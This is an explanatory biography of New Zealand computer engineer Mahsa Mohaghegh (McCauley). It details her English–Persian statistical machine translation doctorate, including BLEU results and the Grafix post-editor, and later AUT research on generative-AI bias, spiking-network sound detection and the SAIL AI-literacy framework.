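# Mahsa Mohaghegh: career and work, from English–Persian machine translation to Auckland University of Technology

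## Her career in outline, and how machine translation worked when she began

Mahsa Mohaghegh, also known as Mahsa McCauley, is an Iranian-born New Zealand computer engineer who works on artificial intelligence and natural language processing, the use of computers to process human language. She is an associate professor at Auckland University of Technology (AUT) and its head of Computer and Information Sciences, according to the Institute of Directors' *Dr Mahsa McCauley MInstD*. In 2014 she founded She Sharp, a charitable trust for women in technology, and in 2026 she chaired AI Forum New Zealand, a membership body of businesses, public agencies, universities and individuals concerned with AI. She began her research career in translation, building a system for her doctorate at Massey University that translated between English and Persian, her native language.

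Anyone looking her up needs both her surnames, Mohaghegh and McCauley. She publishes mostly as Mohaghegh, and the online bibliography *Mahsa Mohaghegh* lists at least 25 papers under that name between 2010 and 2025. Her public roles tend to appear under McCauley, as in the AI Forum's *AI and our Human world* (2026), a set of slides that lists the Forum's executive council. AUT used both surnames in *Dr Mahsa Mohaghegh (McCauley)* (2026), a notice of her appointment to New Zealand's national commission for UNESCO.

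She took her first two degrees in Iran, though accounts of them differ slightly. In a 2013 interview with the magazine of Unitec, a tertiary institution in Auckland, she described a bachelor's degree in computer engineering, covering software and hardware, and a master's on sensor networks, for which she designed a way to improve their quality of service. Indian Newslink reprinted part of the article as *Computer Science evades gender equality*. A later profile, Auckland NZ's *Inspiring women into tech careers*, lists the bachelor's as software development engineering and the master's as computer architecture. It seems most likely that sensor networks were her research topic within a computer architecture degree. She was one of two women on the master's course according to the Auckland NZ profile, but the only woman among 50 men according to Julie Cleaver's *Women in Design and Creative Technologies*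 (2018).

Cleaver writes that Mohaghegh came from Iran to Massey University in 2008 on two scholarships. Massey's repository lists her doctoral thesis, *English-Persian phrase-based statistical machine translation*, as issued in 2012 and deposited in August 2013. Most biographies date the degree to 2013 because she graduated that year, according to Massey University's *Staff and alumni named Women of Influence finalists*. Her subject was computer engineering, as the thesis states, although Massey University's *Massey recognises top alumni, teachers and researchers in 2020 awards* (2020) gives it as computer science.

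By the southern autumn of 2013 she was lecturing in computing at Unitec. She moved to AUT as a lecturer in February 2017, according to her AUT staff profile, *Mahsa Mohaghegh*. She later became a senior lecturer and still held that rank in September 2024, when the university published *Dr Mahsa Mohaghegh* (2024). By 2026 she was an associate professor.

### Translation by probability

When Mohaghegh began her doctorate, most programs that translated between Persian and English followed rules written by hand. Mohaghegh, Sarrafzadeh and Moir surveyed them in *Improved Language Modeling for English-Persian Statistical Machine Translation* (2010). One was Shiraz, a prototype from New Mexico State University that translated Persian news into English between 1997 and 1999 with a dictionary of about 50,000 words, a grammatical parser and a program for analysing word forms. Few of these systems had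 published scores on any standard test, so their quality is hard to judge.

Statistical machine translation (SMT) does not use such rules. Instead, a program estimates how probable each possible translation is from a parallel corpus, a collection of texts in two languages with the sentences matched up. To adapt the system to another language or another kind of text, developers retrain it on new data. Most laboratories preferred this method around 2010, and Google used it when it added Persian to Google Translate in June 2009. Neural networks have since displaced it, and Mohaghegh told Auckland NZ that the technology of her PhD is now redundant.

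Call the source sentence s and a candidate translation t. The program wants the t with the highest P(t|s), the probability of t given s. It gets there by way of Bayes' rule:

P(t|s) = P(t) × P(s|t) / P(s)

The source sentence is the same for every candidate translation, so P(s) does not affect the ranking and the program ignores it. The central rule of SMT is therefore to choose the t that maximises P(t) × P(s|t).

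For a translation into Persian, P(t) is the probability that a Persian writer would produce the sentence t, regardless of what it translates. P(s|t) is the probability that t would be translated into English as s, which is the reverse of the direction the program is translating. Using these two probabilities splits the work in two. Fluency depends mainly on P(t), which a program can learn from Persian text alone. Only P(s|t) needs parallel text, which is much harder to find.

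An n-gram language model supplies P(t). An n-gram is a run of n words, and the model is a table with the probability of each word given the n − 1 words before it. In a two-word model, the probability that *khāndam* ("I read", past tense) follows *nāme-i* ("a letter") is the number of times that pair occurs in the training text, divided by the number of times *nāme-i* occurs. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words in the sentence gives P(t). A pair that never occurred would make the product zero, so builders reserve a little probability for unseen sequences. Mohaghegh, Sarrafzadeh and Moir used runs of up to five words, taken from BBC Persian news and a mixed collection of their own.

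P(s|t) comes from the phrase table, a long list of matching runs of words in the two languages, with a probability for each match. A "phrase" here is any run of words paired up in the training data, whether or not it is a grammatical phrase. In a 2013 interview reprinted by Indian Newslink, Mohaghegh explained that phrases are used because a single word has several potential meanings, which the words around it usually narrow down.

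The third component, the decoder, searches through possible translations. All but very short sentences have far too many for a program to score them all. The decoder in Moses, the open-source toolkit that Mohaghegh used, builds the output from left to right, each time adding a phrase that translates source words not yet covered. It keeps a "beam" of promising partial translations and discards the rest.

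### Matching sentences and words

The program builds the phrase table automatically from the parallel corpus, but the corpus's sentences first have to be aligned. Translators merge sentences, split them and leave some out, so the tenth sentence of an English article may correspond to the eighth or twelfth of the Persian one. Alignment programs use the fact that long sentences tend to have long translations. Mohaghegh, Sarrafzadeh and Moir used one from Microsoft that first matches sentences by length, learns likely word pairs from the best matches, and then uses those pairs to align the text again. They also aligned sentences by hand to improve the results.

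The next step is word alignment, which GIZA++, the tool they used, does without a dictionary. It starts by treating every Persian word in a sentence pair as a possible match for every English word in that pair. Over thousands of pairs, *nāme* keeps appearing opposite sentences that contain "letter" while the words around it vary, so the program raises its estimate for that match. Once *nāme* is matched with "letter", the other Persian words are more likely to match the remaining English words, so those estimates improve too. The program repeats the calculation until the estimates settle. A script then extracts the matching runs of words and adds them to the phrase table.

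The three researchers considered alignment the hardest problem in SMT. A word in one language may have no counterpart in the other, and a single English word may need a Persian phrase.

### Working through "I read a letter"

English puts the verb between the subject and object, while Persian normally puts it last, as in *man nāme-i khāndam*, word for word "I letter-a read". The ending *-i* means "a", and the *-am* on the verb already marks the subject as "I".

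The decoder might compare that sentence with *man khāndam nāme-i*, which has the right words in English order. Using invented probabilities, suppose a two-word language model gives *man* a probability of 0.1 at the start of a sentence. For the Persian order, it then gives 0.02 for *nāme-i* after *man*, 0.2 for *khāndam* after *nāme-i*, and 0.5 for the sentence ending after *khāndam*. For the English order, it gives 0.03 for *khāndam* after *man*, 0.01 for *nāme-i* after *khāndam*, and 0.02 for the sentence ending after *nāme-i*, since Persian sentences seldom end with the object.

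The phrase table gives 0.8 for *man* as "I", 0.5 for *nāme-i* as "a letter" and 0.6 for *khāndam* as "read", which multiply to a score of 0.24 if the phrases stay in Persian order. Phrase-based systems also lower the score when the order changes. Suppose that changing to English order halves it to 0.12.

| Candidate (invented figures) | P(t) | P(s\|t) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *man nāme-i khāndam* ("I letter-a read") | 0.0002 | 0.12 | 0.000024 |
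| *man khāndam nāme-i* ("I read letter-a") | 0.0000006 | 0.24 | 0.000000144 |

The Persian word order scores about 170 times higher overall, even though the translation model alone gives the English order a higher score. The language model corrects the grammar, although it contains no rules about verbs.

After two Persian words, the English order scores higher because *khāndam* is more likely to follow *man*, has a better phrase probability and incurs no reordering penalty. A decoder that always took the best next step would go wrong here. Beam search lowers that risk by keeping several partial translations, though it can still discard the right one too early.

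Longer sentences make this worse. In "I read a letter to my sister in the garden last night", the verb is the second word, but in Persian it would normally come at the end. The decoder has to leave "read" untranslated until it has translated the ten words after it. By then, the Persian word for "letter" may be too far back for even a five-word language model, which uses only the previous four words.

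### Scoring the output

People can take months to judge translations, and they have to start again for every new version of a system. Researchers therefore rely on automatic scores, above all BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), which was developed at IBM. BLEU measures how closely a program's output matches a human reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 1. It takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, then multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root. Output shorter than the reference is penalized, so a program can't score well by producing only a few words that are likely to be correct. The score is calculated over a whole test set because a three-word sentence, for example, contains no four-word runs.

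The letter example shows this weakness. If the reference is *man nāme-i khāndam*, then *yek nāme khāndam* is also a good translation, because *yek* is another way to say "a" and Persian often drops the pronoun. Yet only one of its three words matches the reference. The ungrammatical *man khāndam nāme-i* matches on all three, and neither version shares a two-word run with the reference, so BLEU would score the worse translation higher. Over a large test set such accidents partly cancel out, and several references for each sentence help, but a good translation that differs from the reference still scores badly. Mohaghegh, Sarrafzadeh and Moir themselves warned that a higher BLEU score need not mean a more accurate translation.

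### Why Persian was difficult

Persian word forms caused trouble as well as word order. A Persian verb can say in one word what takes several in English. For example, *nakhāndam* is "I did not read" and *khāndamash* is "I read it". A simple n-gram model treats each form as an unrelated word, so even a common verb may be rare in any one form, and the model's estimates then rest on very few examples. Borrowed words add more forms, because some keep the grammar of their original language. *Ketāb*, "book", has a Persian plural, *ketābhā*, and an Arabic one, *kotob*.

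Inconsistent spelling divides the counts further. Persian uses an extended form of the Arabic script, and writers differ over whether to join a prefix or ending to its word, leave a space, or insert a special half-space. If a writer puts a full space before the *-i* of *nāme-i*, for example, a program counts two words. Some keyboards also produce Arabic character codes for letters that look the same as the Persian ones, and a computer treats these as different spellings. Builders had to make the spelling and punctuation consistent before training.

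More data would have eased most of these problems, but little was available. Mohaghegh, Sarrafzadeh and Moir wrote that a parallel corpus needs billions of sentences to be effective. That figure is far too high for the research systems of the time, many of which trained on one or two million sentence pairs from the European Parliament's debates. Persian had far fewer. The Shiraz project had left about 3,000 aligned sentences, a corpus sold by the European Language Resources Association held roughly 100,000, and one from Tehran held about 150,000. Text in Persian alone was easier to find, with several collections of between 37 and 56 million words, so a researcher could train a decent language model but had very little data for learning the phrase table. In 2011 Mohaghegh, in *Improving Persian-English Statistical Machine Translation*, still found no parallel corpus of adequate size, and she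 considered this a main reason so few people worked on the language pair.

The Tehran corpus came from film subtitles. In *PersianSMT*, Pilevar and Faili (2010) also used subtitles for a translation system at the University of Tehran, partly to find out whether they were good enough training material. Subtitles exist in many languages and are short, which makes training and decoding faster. Mohaghegh, Sarrafzadeh and Moir estimate that at most 10 to 12 words appear on the screen. But subtitles are dialogue, so a phrase table built from them lacks much of the vocabulary of a newspaper, and a language model trained on news gives low probabilities to film dialogue. Researchers call the kind of text a corpus comes from its domain. So little Persian text was available that someone building a system could easily end up with a phrase table from one domain and a language model from another.

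## The doctoral research: building and testing an English–Persian translation system

Mohaghegh called her system PeEn-SMT, and its first version was built from very little data. She and her colleagues used the Moses toolkit to train it on 817 pairs of English and Persian sentences from BBC and United Nations news, then on 1,011 and finally on 2,343. They combined each set with three Persian language models, the largest built from 7,005 sentences. The nine combinations scored between 0.08 and 0.11 on BLEU, according to *Improved Language Modeling for English-Persian Statistical Machine Translation*.

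In *Performance evaluation of various training data in English-Persian Statistical Machine Translation*, Mohaghegh and Sarrafzadeh (2010) concluded from these tests that a larger parallel corpus helps only if the language model grows in proportion, and they presented this as a new finding. The evidence was thin, because the scores differed by a few hundredths and the best one came from pairing the 2,343-sentence corpus with the 7,005-sentence model, although the 1,066-sentence model was closer in size.

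Even 0.11 is probably too high a score for the prototype. The researchers also scored its output with IBM's version of BLEU, which never gave more than 0.0071. In one test of the largest corpus and language model, about one output word in ten matched the reference translation, and about one two-word sequence in 200 did. Applying the usual BLEU formula to those proportions and the ones for longer sequences gives about 0.006. The higher scores must come from some other calculation, which the researchers did not explain.

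### More data, and the right kind

By 2011 Mohaghegh had far more text. She had almost 100,000 sentence pairs, mostly from bilingual news sites, and the Tehran subtitle corpus, which had grown to 612,086 pairs. For the language model she could choose between the small BBC collection, the archive of the newspaper *Hamshahri*, and stories from IRNA, Iran's state news agency.

The decoder in this version weighed more than the two probabilities in the basic rule of SMT. It gave each candidate translation t of a source sentence s a total score:

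score(t) = λ₁h₁(s,t) + λ₂h₂(s,t) + … + λₙhₙ(s,t)

Each h is one measure of the candidate, such as the logarithm of its language-model probability, the logarithm of its phrase probabilities, how far its phrases have moved, or how many words it contains. Each λ is the weight given to that measure. If the only measures are the logarithms of P(t) and P(s|t), both with a weight of 1, the sum ranks candidates in the same order as the product P(t) × P(s|t). A tuning program sets the weights by repeatedly translating a small sample and keeping the values that score best.

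Mohaghegh and her colleagues trained five systems on increasing amounts of news text, one on subtitles and one on a mixture, and tested each with all three language models. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into Persian.

| Parallel corpus | Sentence pairs | BBC model (0.6 million words) | *Hamshahri* model (65.9 million) | IRNA model (66.3 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, smallest set | 9,351 | 0.1417 | 0.1081 | 0.2472 |
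| News, largest set | 46,759 | 0.2865 | 0.2127 | 0.3496 |
| Film subtitles | 612,086 | 0.1312 | 0.0127 | 0.0535 |
| News and subtitles | 618,039 | 0.2152 | 0.0856 | 0.1838 |

With the IRNA model, the largest news set scored more than six times as high as a subtitle corpus 13 times its size. Adding subtitles to news also made the results worse. The researchers concluded that matching the domains of the parallel corpus, the language model and the text to be translated matters more than collecting as much data as possible.

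That is a reasonable reading of the subtitle results, but the test was weak. It used a single news article, so a phrase table learned from film dialogue was bound to do badly. The subtitles may also have been poor material. *Developing an Open-domain English-Farsi Translation System Using AFEC* (Jabbari, Bakhshaei and colleagues, 2012) describes a rival system from Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran, which was built without the same subtitle corpus because the corpus was noisy. (Farsi is another name for Persian.) Size still mattered within a domain, since going from 9,351 to 46,759 news pairs raised the score with every language model.

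The difference between the two big language models is harder to explain. Both were built from Iranian news and differed in length by less than 1%, yet with the largest news corpus, *Hamshahri* scored 0.2127 and IRNA 0.3496. The BBC model also beat *Hamshahri* with about a hundredth of the words. "News" is evidently too broad a category to explain these results. IRNA's stories may have been closer to the test article in topic or style, or *Hamshahri*'s text may have followed different spelling conventions, which would have reduced n-gram matches. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

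Pilevar and Faili had already run a cleaner test of the domain effect with PersianSMT, using two kinds of test text of about 2,500 sentences each. On film subtitles, a language model built from subtitles scored 0.242 and one built from *Hamshahri* scored only 0.117, although the newspaper model had ten times as many words. On example sentences from an English grammar book, the newspaper model did better, scoring 0.112 against 0.078 for the subtitle model. This reversal fits the domain explanation, so Mohaghegh's conclusion was probably right, though Pilevar and Faili's experiment supports it better than her own.

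### The comparison with Google

Google Translate scored 0.2611 on the same news article, well below PeEn-SMT's best result of 0.3496. PeEn-SMT also did better on the other four automatic measures, though only narrowly on METEOR (0.5151 to 0.5008).

A win on one article is weak evidence about the two systems in general. The comparison also favoured PeEn-SMT because Mohaghegh and her colleagues tried 21 combinations of parallel corpus and language model on that article. Only six beat Google on BLEU, and none of those used the *Hamshahri* model. A fairer test would have chosen the best combination on one set of texts and then compared it with Google on another.

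From Persian into English, Google scored slightly higher. *An Overview of the Challenges and Progress in PeEn-SMT*, by Mohaghegh and Sarrafzadeh, reports 0.3453 for Google and 0.3332 for their best system. They had tried two English language models, one built from European Parliament debates and the other from news commentary, and the second raised their score from 0.2576 to 0.3332. They attributed the improvement to size, describing the news model as 18 times larger, but by their own word counts it was only about 10% larger, at 44.9 million words against 40.6 million. Domain is the more likely cause, since the test text was also news, so the result supports their main argument better than they noticed.

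### Phrases with gaps

Choosing better data did not solve the problem of moving the verb in long sentences. Mohaghegh therefore tried Joshua, an open-source toolkit for hierarchical translation, in which phrases can contain gaps.

A hierarchical program learns its rules from the same aligned sentences. Suppose it has matched "read a letter" with *nāme-i khāndam*, and also "a letter" with *nāme-i*. It can take the shorter match out of the longer one and leave a numbered gap X₁ in both languages:

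X → ⟨read X₁, X₁ *khāndam*⟩

The rule puts whatever follows "read" in English before *khāndam* in Persian. If X₁ is "a letter", the Persian is *nāme-i khāndam*. If X₁ is "a letter to my sister", other rules translate that phrase separately, and the verb still goes at the end. The program learned this word order from examples, without anyone writing a grammar rule. It assigns the rule a probability, as it does for an ordinary phrase. Such programs usually limit how many words a gap like X₁ can cover, so very long sentences remain difficult.

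Mohaghegh and Sarrafzadeh (2012), in *A Hierarchical Phrase-Based Model for English-Persian Statistical Machine Translation*, compared the toolkits on several corpora. Joshua did better from English into Persian, and Moses from Persian into English. By contrast, Kathol and Zheng (2008), in *Strategies for Building a Farsi-English SMT System from Limited Resources*, report an earlier experiment at SRI International, an American research institute, in which hierarchical phrases raised BLEU from 0.289 to 0.337 into English but only from 0.216 to 0.220 into Persian. Their training text was transcribed speech, which may account for some of the difference. Hierarchical phrases helped with Persian in both projects, but it is not clear which direction gains more.

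### Grafix: correcting the output by rule

Joshua's Persian output still contained grammatical errors, many of them recurring. To fix them, Mohaghegh used automatic post-editing, in which a second program corrects the first one's output. Other researchers had mostly used statistical programs to correct rule-based translations. She instead used a set of hand-written rules, called Grafix, to correct statistical translations. *GRAFIX* (Mohaghegh, Sarrafzadeh and Mohammadi, 2012) describes three levels of correction.

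The first level deals with English words that Joshua failed to translate. Grafix looks each up in a dictionary and inserts the first Persian meaning listed, on the assumption that it is the most common. It does not check whether that meaning suits the sentence. If the dictionary has no entry, as with many names, another component spells the word in Persian script, using patterns learned from about 4,600 examples.

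At the second level, a tagger labels every word with its part of speech, and four rules check for suspicious sequences. If *ke* ("that") introduces a clause with no verb, for instance, Grafix usually adds *ast* ("is"). Another rule moves an ordinary adjective from before its noun to after it. Some of these repairs are crude. Adding *ast* makes the clause grammatical, but the missing verb may have been a different one, and one rule deletes a fragment that it cannot interpret.

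The third level uses a parser to build a dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it modifies, normally with the main verb at the root. The researchers trained both the tagger and the parser on the Persian Dependency Treebank, a collection of about 12,500 sentences with grammatical labels added by hand. Grafix then applies six rules to the tree. One makes a noun singular after a number, as Persian requires. Another completes compound verbs, which consist of a noun or adjective and a simple verb. PersianSMT often left out one part of these verbs, translating "watches" as *negāh* instead of *negāh mikonad*. Grafix looks up the remaining part in a lexicon of Persian verbs and adds the missing one.

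Under the verb-final rule, Grafix moves a misplaced verb to the end of the sentence. For example, the system might translate the present-tense sentence "I read a letter" as *man mikhānam yek nāme rā*, which keeps the English word order and marks the object with *rā*. The parser identifies *mikhānam* ("read") as the root, *man* ("I") as its subject and *yek nāme rā* ("a letter") as its object. Grafix then checks whether the root is just before the full stop. Since it isn't, Grafix moves it there, producing the correct sentence *man yek nāme rā mikhānam*. If the verb were a compound, Grafix would move its other half too.

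A program that applies the rule literally can also damage correct sentences. In Persian, "I know that he came" is *midānam ke u āmad*, which starts with the main verb, *midānam* ("I know"). Moving that verb to the end would spoil the sentence. In *A Three-Layer Architecture for Automatic Post-Editing System Using Rule-Based Paradigm*, Mohaghegh, Sarrafzadeh and Mohammadi (2013) say they compared their error patterns with the treebank to avoid matching correct sentences, but they describe no exception for this common construction.

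### How much Grafix helped

The researchers trained Joshua on about 83,000 sentence pairs, with the subtitles removed, and kept the IRNA language model. They tested it on eight short texts from bilingual websites, 153 sentences in all, and scored the Persian output before and after Grafix corrected it.

| Test set | English words | BLEU before | BLEU after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | 0.6523 | 0.6770 | +0.0247 |
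| 2 | 218 | 0.2232 | 0.2187 | −0.0045 |
| 3 | 371 | 0.5914 | 0.7388 | +0.1474 |
| 4 | 362 | 0.1365 | 0.1214 | −0.0151 |
| 5 | 101 | 0.7925 | 0.8716 | +0.0791 |
| 6 | 354 | 0.2738 | 0.2779 | +0.0041 |
| 7 | 555 | 0.2945 | 0.2951 | +0.0006 |
| 8 | 259 | 0.4048 | 0.4089 | +0.0041 |

BLEU rose in six sets and fell in two, but three of the rises were below 0.005, too small to mean much on texts this short. Almost all of the average gain came from sets 3 and 5. On set 5, BLEU rose but NIST fell, a second measure that gives more credit for matching rarer word sequences. The researchers blamed the losses mainly on the component that respells English words. In set 4, a religious text, some of its output changed the meaning of the sentence.

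The scores before correction are also odd, because a BLEU of 0.79 against a single reference is extraordinarily high for a system with so little training data. The training corpus came largely from bilingual websites, so it may have contained some of the test text or very similar text. The researchers do not mention checking for this.

They trusted human judgement more than BLEU for assessing grammatical changes, and asked two annotators whether Grafix had made each sentence more fluent, less fluent or neither. One judged 47 sentences improved and the other 43. Each judged 11 worse and the rest, a majority, unchanged. By their ratings, Grafix improved fluency about four times as often as it reduced it.

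In her thesis, Mohaghegh says that post-editing improved the output "by at least 25%". This figure is the share of sentences that both annotators called improved. It does not measure how much better those sentences became or whether they became good translations. The 2012 paper also pairs this 25% with "a loss of at most 7%", but the 7% is the average share that the annotators found worse. The annotators agreed that 25% of the sentences were better and 3% were worse. On average, they rated 29% better and 7% worse.

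The 25% figure also contains a small arithmetical error. The published table of agreement adds up to 155 sentences, but there were only 153. It lists 39 sentences that both annotators thought improved, but the rest of the table matches each annotator's total only if that number is 37, which would make the share 24%. A bigger limitation is that the annotators apparently knew they were rating the corrected version, and they disagreed about whether the correction had helped or harmed several sentences.

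Mohaghegh also concluded in the thesis that rules are better than statistical methods for post-editing. The Grafix experiments are some evidence that rules can help, but they don't include a statistical post-editor for the same output, so they can't show which is better.

### First, largest and best?

Several groups had applied SMT to English and Persian before Mohaghegh's project, although she wrote in her thesis that it did so "for the first time". In *Transonics*, Ettelaie, Gandhe and colleagues (2005) presented a prototype that translated speech between English-speaking doctors and Persian-speaking patients. Mohaghegh knew of it and described it as partly statistical, since it first tried to match what a speaker said to a known medical concept and used SMT as a backup.

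At the American firm BBN, Kao, Saleem and colleagues built a phrase-based translator for both directions in 90 days, described in *Rapid Development of an English/Farsi Speech-to-Speech Translation System* (2008). The work was part of a US military research programme, which tested the system in July 2007. Its BLEU score into Persian reached 0.189. Google's public service followed in June 2009. The 2008 SRI work also undercuts a narrower claim in the 2012 Grafix paper, that nobody had used hierarchical SMT for this language pair before.

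The claim is easier to defend for academic work on general written text. BBN and Transonics dealt with spoken dialogue in particular settings, and Google was a company with resources no university had. By 2009, Mohaghegh had a small prototype trained on news. But PersianSMT's developers called theirs a first attempt too, and the two teams' papers appeared one after the other in the proceedings of the same 2010 conference, so it is hard to claim more than that she was among the first researchers in this narrower field.

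In the thesis she also describes her parallel corpus as the largest then available for the two languages. The largest corpus in her 2011 experiments had 618,039 sentence pairs and 5.4 million English words. In 2012 Jabbari and colleagues described one with 700,916 pairs and 14.8 million English words, so if hers was ever the largest, it was only briefly.

Mohaghegh wrote that the finished system "noticeably exceeds other currently available solutions". The published evidence for this is weak. The win over Google came from one article, before she had built Grafix, and the Grafix papers compare the system only with itself. Google was also a weak baseline in Persian. Venugopal (2010), in *Five more languages on translate.google.com*, writes that Persian had been Google Translate's first "alpha" language, meaning that users should expect less fluent results. PersianSMT also beat Google, by 0.112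 to 0.054 on the grammar-book sentences. Nobody ran PeEn-SMT, PersianSMT and the Amirkabir system on the same test, so their BLEU scores can't be used to rank them.

In *Orthographic and Morphological Processing for Persian-to-English Statistical Machine Translation*, Rasooli, El Kholy and Habash (2013) listed Grafix among earlier attempts to improve Persian SMT. They raised BLEU by 1.9 points on a 100-point scale by splitting Persian verbs into their parts, but their system still put verbs in the wrong place, especially in long sentences.

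Neural networks, which have since replaced SMT, have no phrase table and need no separate rule for moving the verb. They process the whole source sentence before producing the first word of the translation, and they learn word order together with the rest of the translation task.

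## Posts and research at AUT, and national roles in AI

Mohaghegh was promoted to associate professor between September 2024 and 22 May 2026, when AUT (2026) used her new title in *AUT shaping our AI future*. In New Zealand the rank is one below full professor, so "Professor McCauley" is premature. The evidence for the headship that the Institute of Directors attributes to her is weaker, because AUT's notices of February and May 2026 do not mention it.

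She has also been a Fulbright Scholar at North Carolina A&T State University. Her work there concerns AI in agriculture and cybersecurity, according to SIEBA's speaker biography, *Dr Mahsa McCauley*, which gives no year for the award. The same biography credits her with more than 80 publications, a figure that is hard to check without a full list. The online bibliography lists only 25, but it omits several of her translation papers and her work on AI education.

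She continued to work on language for a few years after her doctorate. She published on word alignment in 2014 and, in 2016, on finding matching English and Māori texts, the kind of material that had been scarce in Persian. Her research then broadened to include spam on Twitter, the severity of Parkinson's disease, robot navigation, the security of networked devices, the sounds of stressed beehives, and a method for matching mentors with women in technology. Three recent projects, each with a colleague as first author, are examples of this range.

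### A review of bias in generative AI

Afreen, Mohaghegh and Doborjeh published *Systematic literature review on bias mitigation in generative AI* in 2025. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code, and can reproduce the prejudices in its training data. The review cites a 2023 analysis of more than 5,000 pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The analysts requested 300 pictures for each of seven well-paid jobs, seven poorly paid jobs and three categories related to crime. The pictures exaggerated racial and gender stereotypes.

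In a systematic review, the reviewers set rules for finding and selecting studies, then report how many they kept at each stage. This lets readers check that the reviewers didn't choose evidence to suit a conclusion. Afreen and colleagues followed PRISMA, a common standard for such reviews, and searched Scopus, Google Scholar and other databases.

Their account of the search is inconsistent, though. They collected nearly 500 papers and included nearly 340, but their breakdown by research method covers only 38. They give the end of the search period as 2023 in one passage and 2024 in another. They also say they searched for reports outside academic journals, but list such reports among their exclusions. It is therefore hard to tell which papers the conclusions rest on, although showing this is much of the purpose of a systematic review.

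They describe bias entering at two stages. A model can learn it from training data that under-represents some groups or records past discrimination. It can also add bias when it makes predictions, for instance by applying patterns that hold only in its training data.

The remedies also act at different stages. Before training, developers can add synthetic examples of under-represented groups. During training, they can teach the model to give unbiased outputs in response to biased inputs, or adjust it according to people's ratings of its answers. After training, a second program can slightly alter each input so that the model can no longer detect a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex. This method works even when the model's inner workings are inaccessible.

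Afreen and colleagues recommend combining diverse data, fairness tests, monitoring and human oversight, and acknowledge that greater fairness can reduce accuracy for some groups. The advice is sensible but doesn't help a developer choose between methods, because they don't compare how much bias each one removes. Their sections on code and audio mostly describe what the products can do, and their long comparison of models even includes a network for removing rain from photographs. The review is more useful as an introduction than as evidence for any particular remedy.

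### Detecting sounds with spiking neurons

The second project was an experiment. Roozbehi, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Multiple Sound Event Detection and Classification*, tried to recognise several sounds at once with a spiking neural network, with Mohaghegh as third author. A neuron in an ordinary artificial network passes on a number. A spiking neuron builds up a voltage and sends a brief pulse when the voltage reaches a threshold. The voltage V follows this equation:

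dV/dt = (−V + I) / τ

I is the current arriving from other neurons, and τ controls how slowly the voltage changes. Without input, the voltage leaks away, so pulses that can trigger a neuron when they arrive close together may not do so when spread over a longer time. Because timing matters in such a network, it is a natural candidate for processing sound.

The new element was a rule for matching power. Electrical power is voltage times current, so the researchers compared V × I in certain neurons with the incoming sound signal X:

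error = X − V × I

The network adjusts its connections to shrink this error, so a neuron's power comes to follow the sound it receives. The researchers then look for peaks of power across the network and treat each as a separate source. An output layer with one neuron for each category identifies the sounds. Training strengthens a connection if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed.

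Other neurons adjust their thresholds to keep their firing near a target rate. The published equation for this adjustment seems to have the wrong sign, because it lowers the threshold of a neuron that already fires too often. The speed of adjustment is also 0.5 in the text but 20 in the list of settings, so another laboratory would struggle to rebuild the network from the paper alone.

They tested it on two public sound collections. TAU-NIGENS places recorded sounds in the acoustics of real rooms, and ESC-50 has 2,000 five-second clips in 50 categories, such as animals and street noise. They compared it with three other networks over ten random splits of the data, each time training on 90% and testing on the rest. In the table, precision is the share of a network's identifications that were correct, recall is the share of the sounds present that it found, and F1 combines the two.

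| Data | Network | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-NIGENS | Spiking | 62.2% | 73.8% | 60.4% | 55.7% |
| TAU-NIGENS | Convolutional recurrent | 65.1% | 72.8% | 63.6% | 61.1% |
| TAU-NIGENS | Simple recurrent | 33.5% | 10.8% | 33.3% | 16.3% |
| TAU-NIGENS | Multilayer perceptron | 57.1% | 32.1% | 52.8% | 43.9% |
| ESC-50 | Spiking | 91.0% | 87.0% | 88.1% | 84.7% |
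| ESC-50 | Convolutional recurrent | 84.1% | 89.8% | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| ESC-50 | Simple recurrent | 41.3% | 34.2% | 40.7% | 26.3% |
| ESC-50 | Multilayer perceptron | 62.0% | 57.1% | 50.1% | 47.8% |

Roozbehi and colleagues emphasise that their spiking network had the highest precision on TAU-NIGENS. It led the convolutional recurrent network, an established design for audio, by one percentage point, a difference they do not mark as statistically significant. They do mark the convolutional recurrent network's leads in accuracy, recall and F1 as significant. On ESC-50, the spiking network had higher accuracy and recall but lower precision and F1.

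Beating the simple recurrent network on TAU-NIGENS means very little, because that network probably learned nothing. The researchers describe a test with three classes of sound. A program that gave the same answer every time would score about 33% on accuracy and recall, 11% on precision and 17% on F1, and the simple network's results are almost exactly the same.

The stronger argument for the spiking network is that it achieved similar accuracy with about a third of the computation. It took about 0.2 seconds for each pass through the training data, while the convolutional recurrent network took about 3.2 times as long. The saving could be useful in a hearing aid or a small sensor.

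The problem of overlapping sounds, which motivated the design, remains unsolved. The researchers show a few examples in which the network picks out separate sources, including a dog barking over an ambulance, but they do not report accuracy separately for overlapping sounds. They call mixed sounds a key remaining challenge and suggest splitting the signal into components first or adding information about where each sound comes from.

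### The SAIL framework for AI literacy

Mohaghegh's work on AI education is more closely related to her public roles. The Scaffolded AI Literacy (SAIL) framework describes what people should understand about AI and be able to do with it at successive stages. Kathryn MacCallum leads the project, according to the University of Canterbury's *New research helps rethink AI literacy in education* (2026).

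The team drew up the framework through a Delphi study, a method for finding agreement among experts. The experts answer questions separately and anonymously, so a senior or talkative person is less likely to sway the rest. The organisers send the experts a summary of the answers, and the experts respond again. This continues until the answers settle or the planned rounds are complete.

*The Scaffolded AI Literacy (SAIL) Framework* (MacCallum, Parsons and Mohaghegh, 2026) describes three rounds. In the first, in mid-2023, the researchers asked the panel 15 detailed questions about the knowledge and skills needed at each of four levels. After removing duplicates, they had 118 statements. In the second round, the experts ranked these and pointed out any that were irrelevant or at the wrong level. The researchers then reorganised the list. For example, they dropped coding from level 2 because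 they considered it a general digital skill. In the third round, which ended in May 2024, the panel mostly suggested small edits.

The finished framework has six categories, ranging from how AI works to its social and cultural effects. Each category appears at every level. The table shows how one strand, on AI vocabulary, gets harder across the levels.

| Level | What the learner can do |
|---|---|
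| 1: Understand and Explore | Recognise and define common AI terms |
| 2: Apply and Integrate | Use those terms to explain how a model learns from data |
| 3: Evaluate and Create | Judge how a model's design affects its abilities and limits |
| AI++: Transform and Develop | Apply advanced concepts to new systems |

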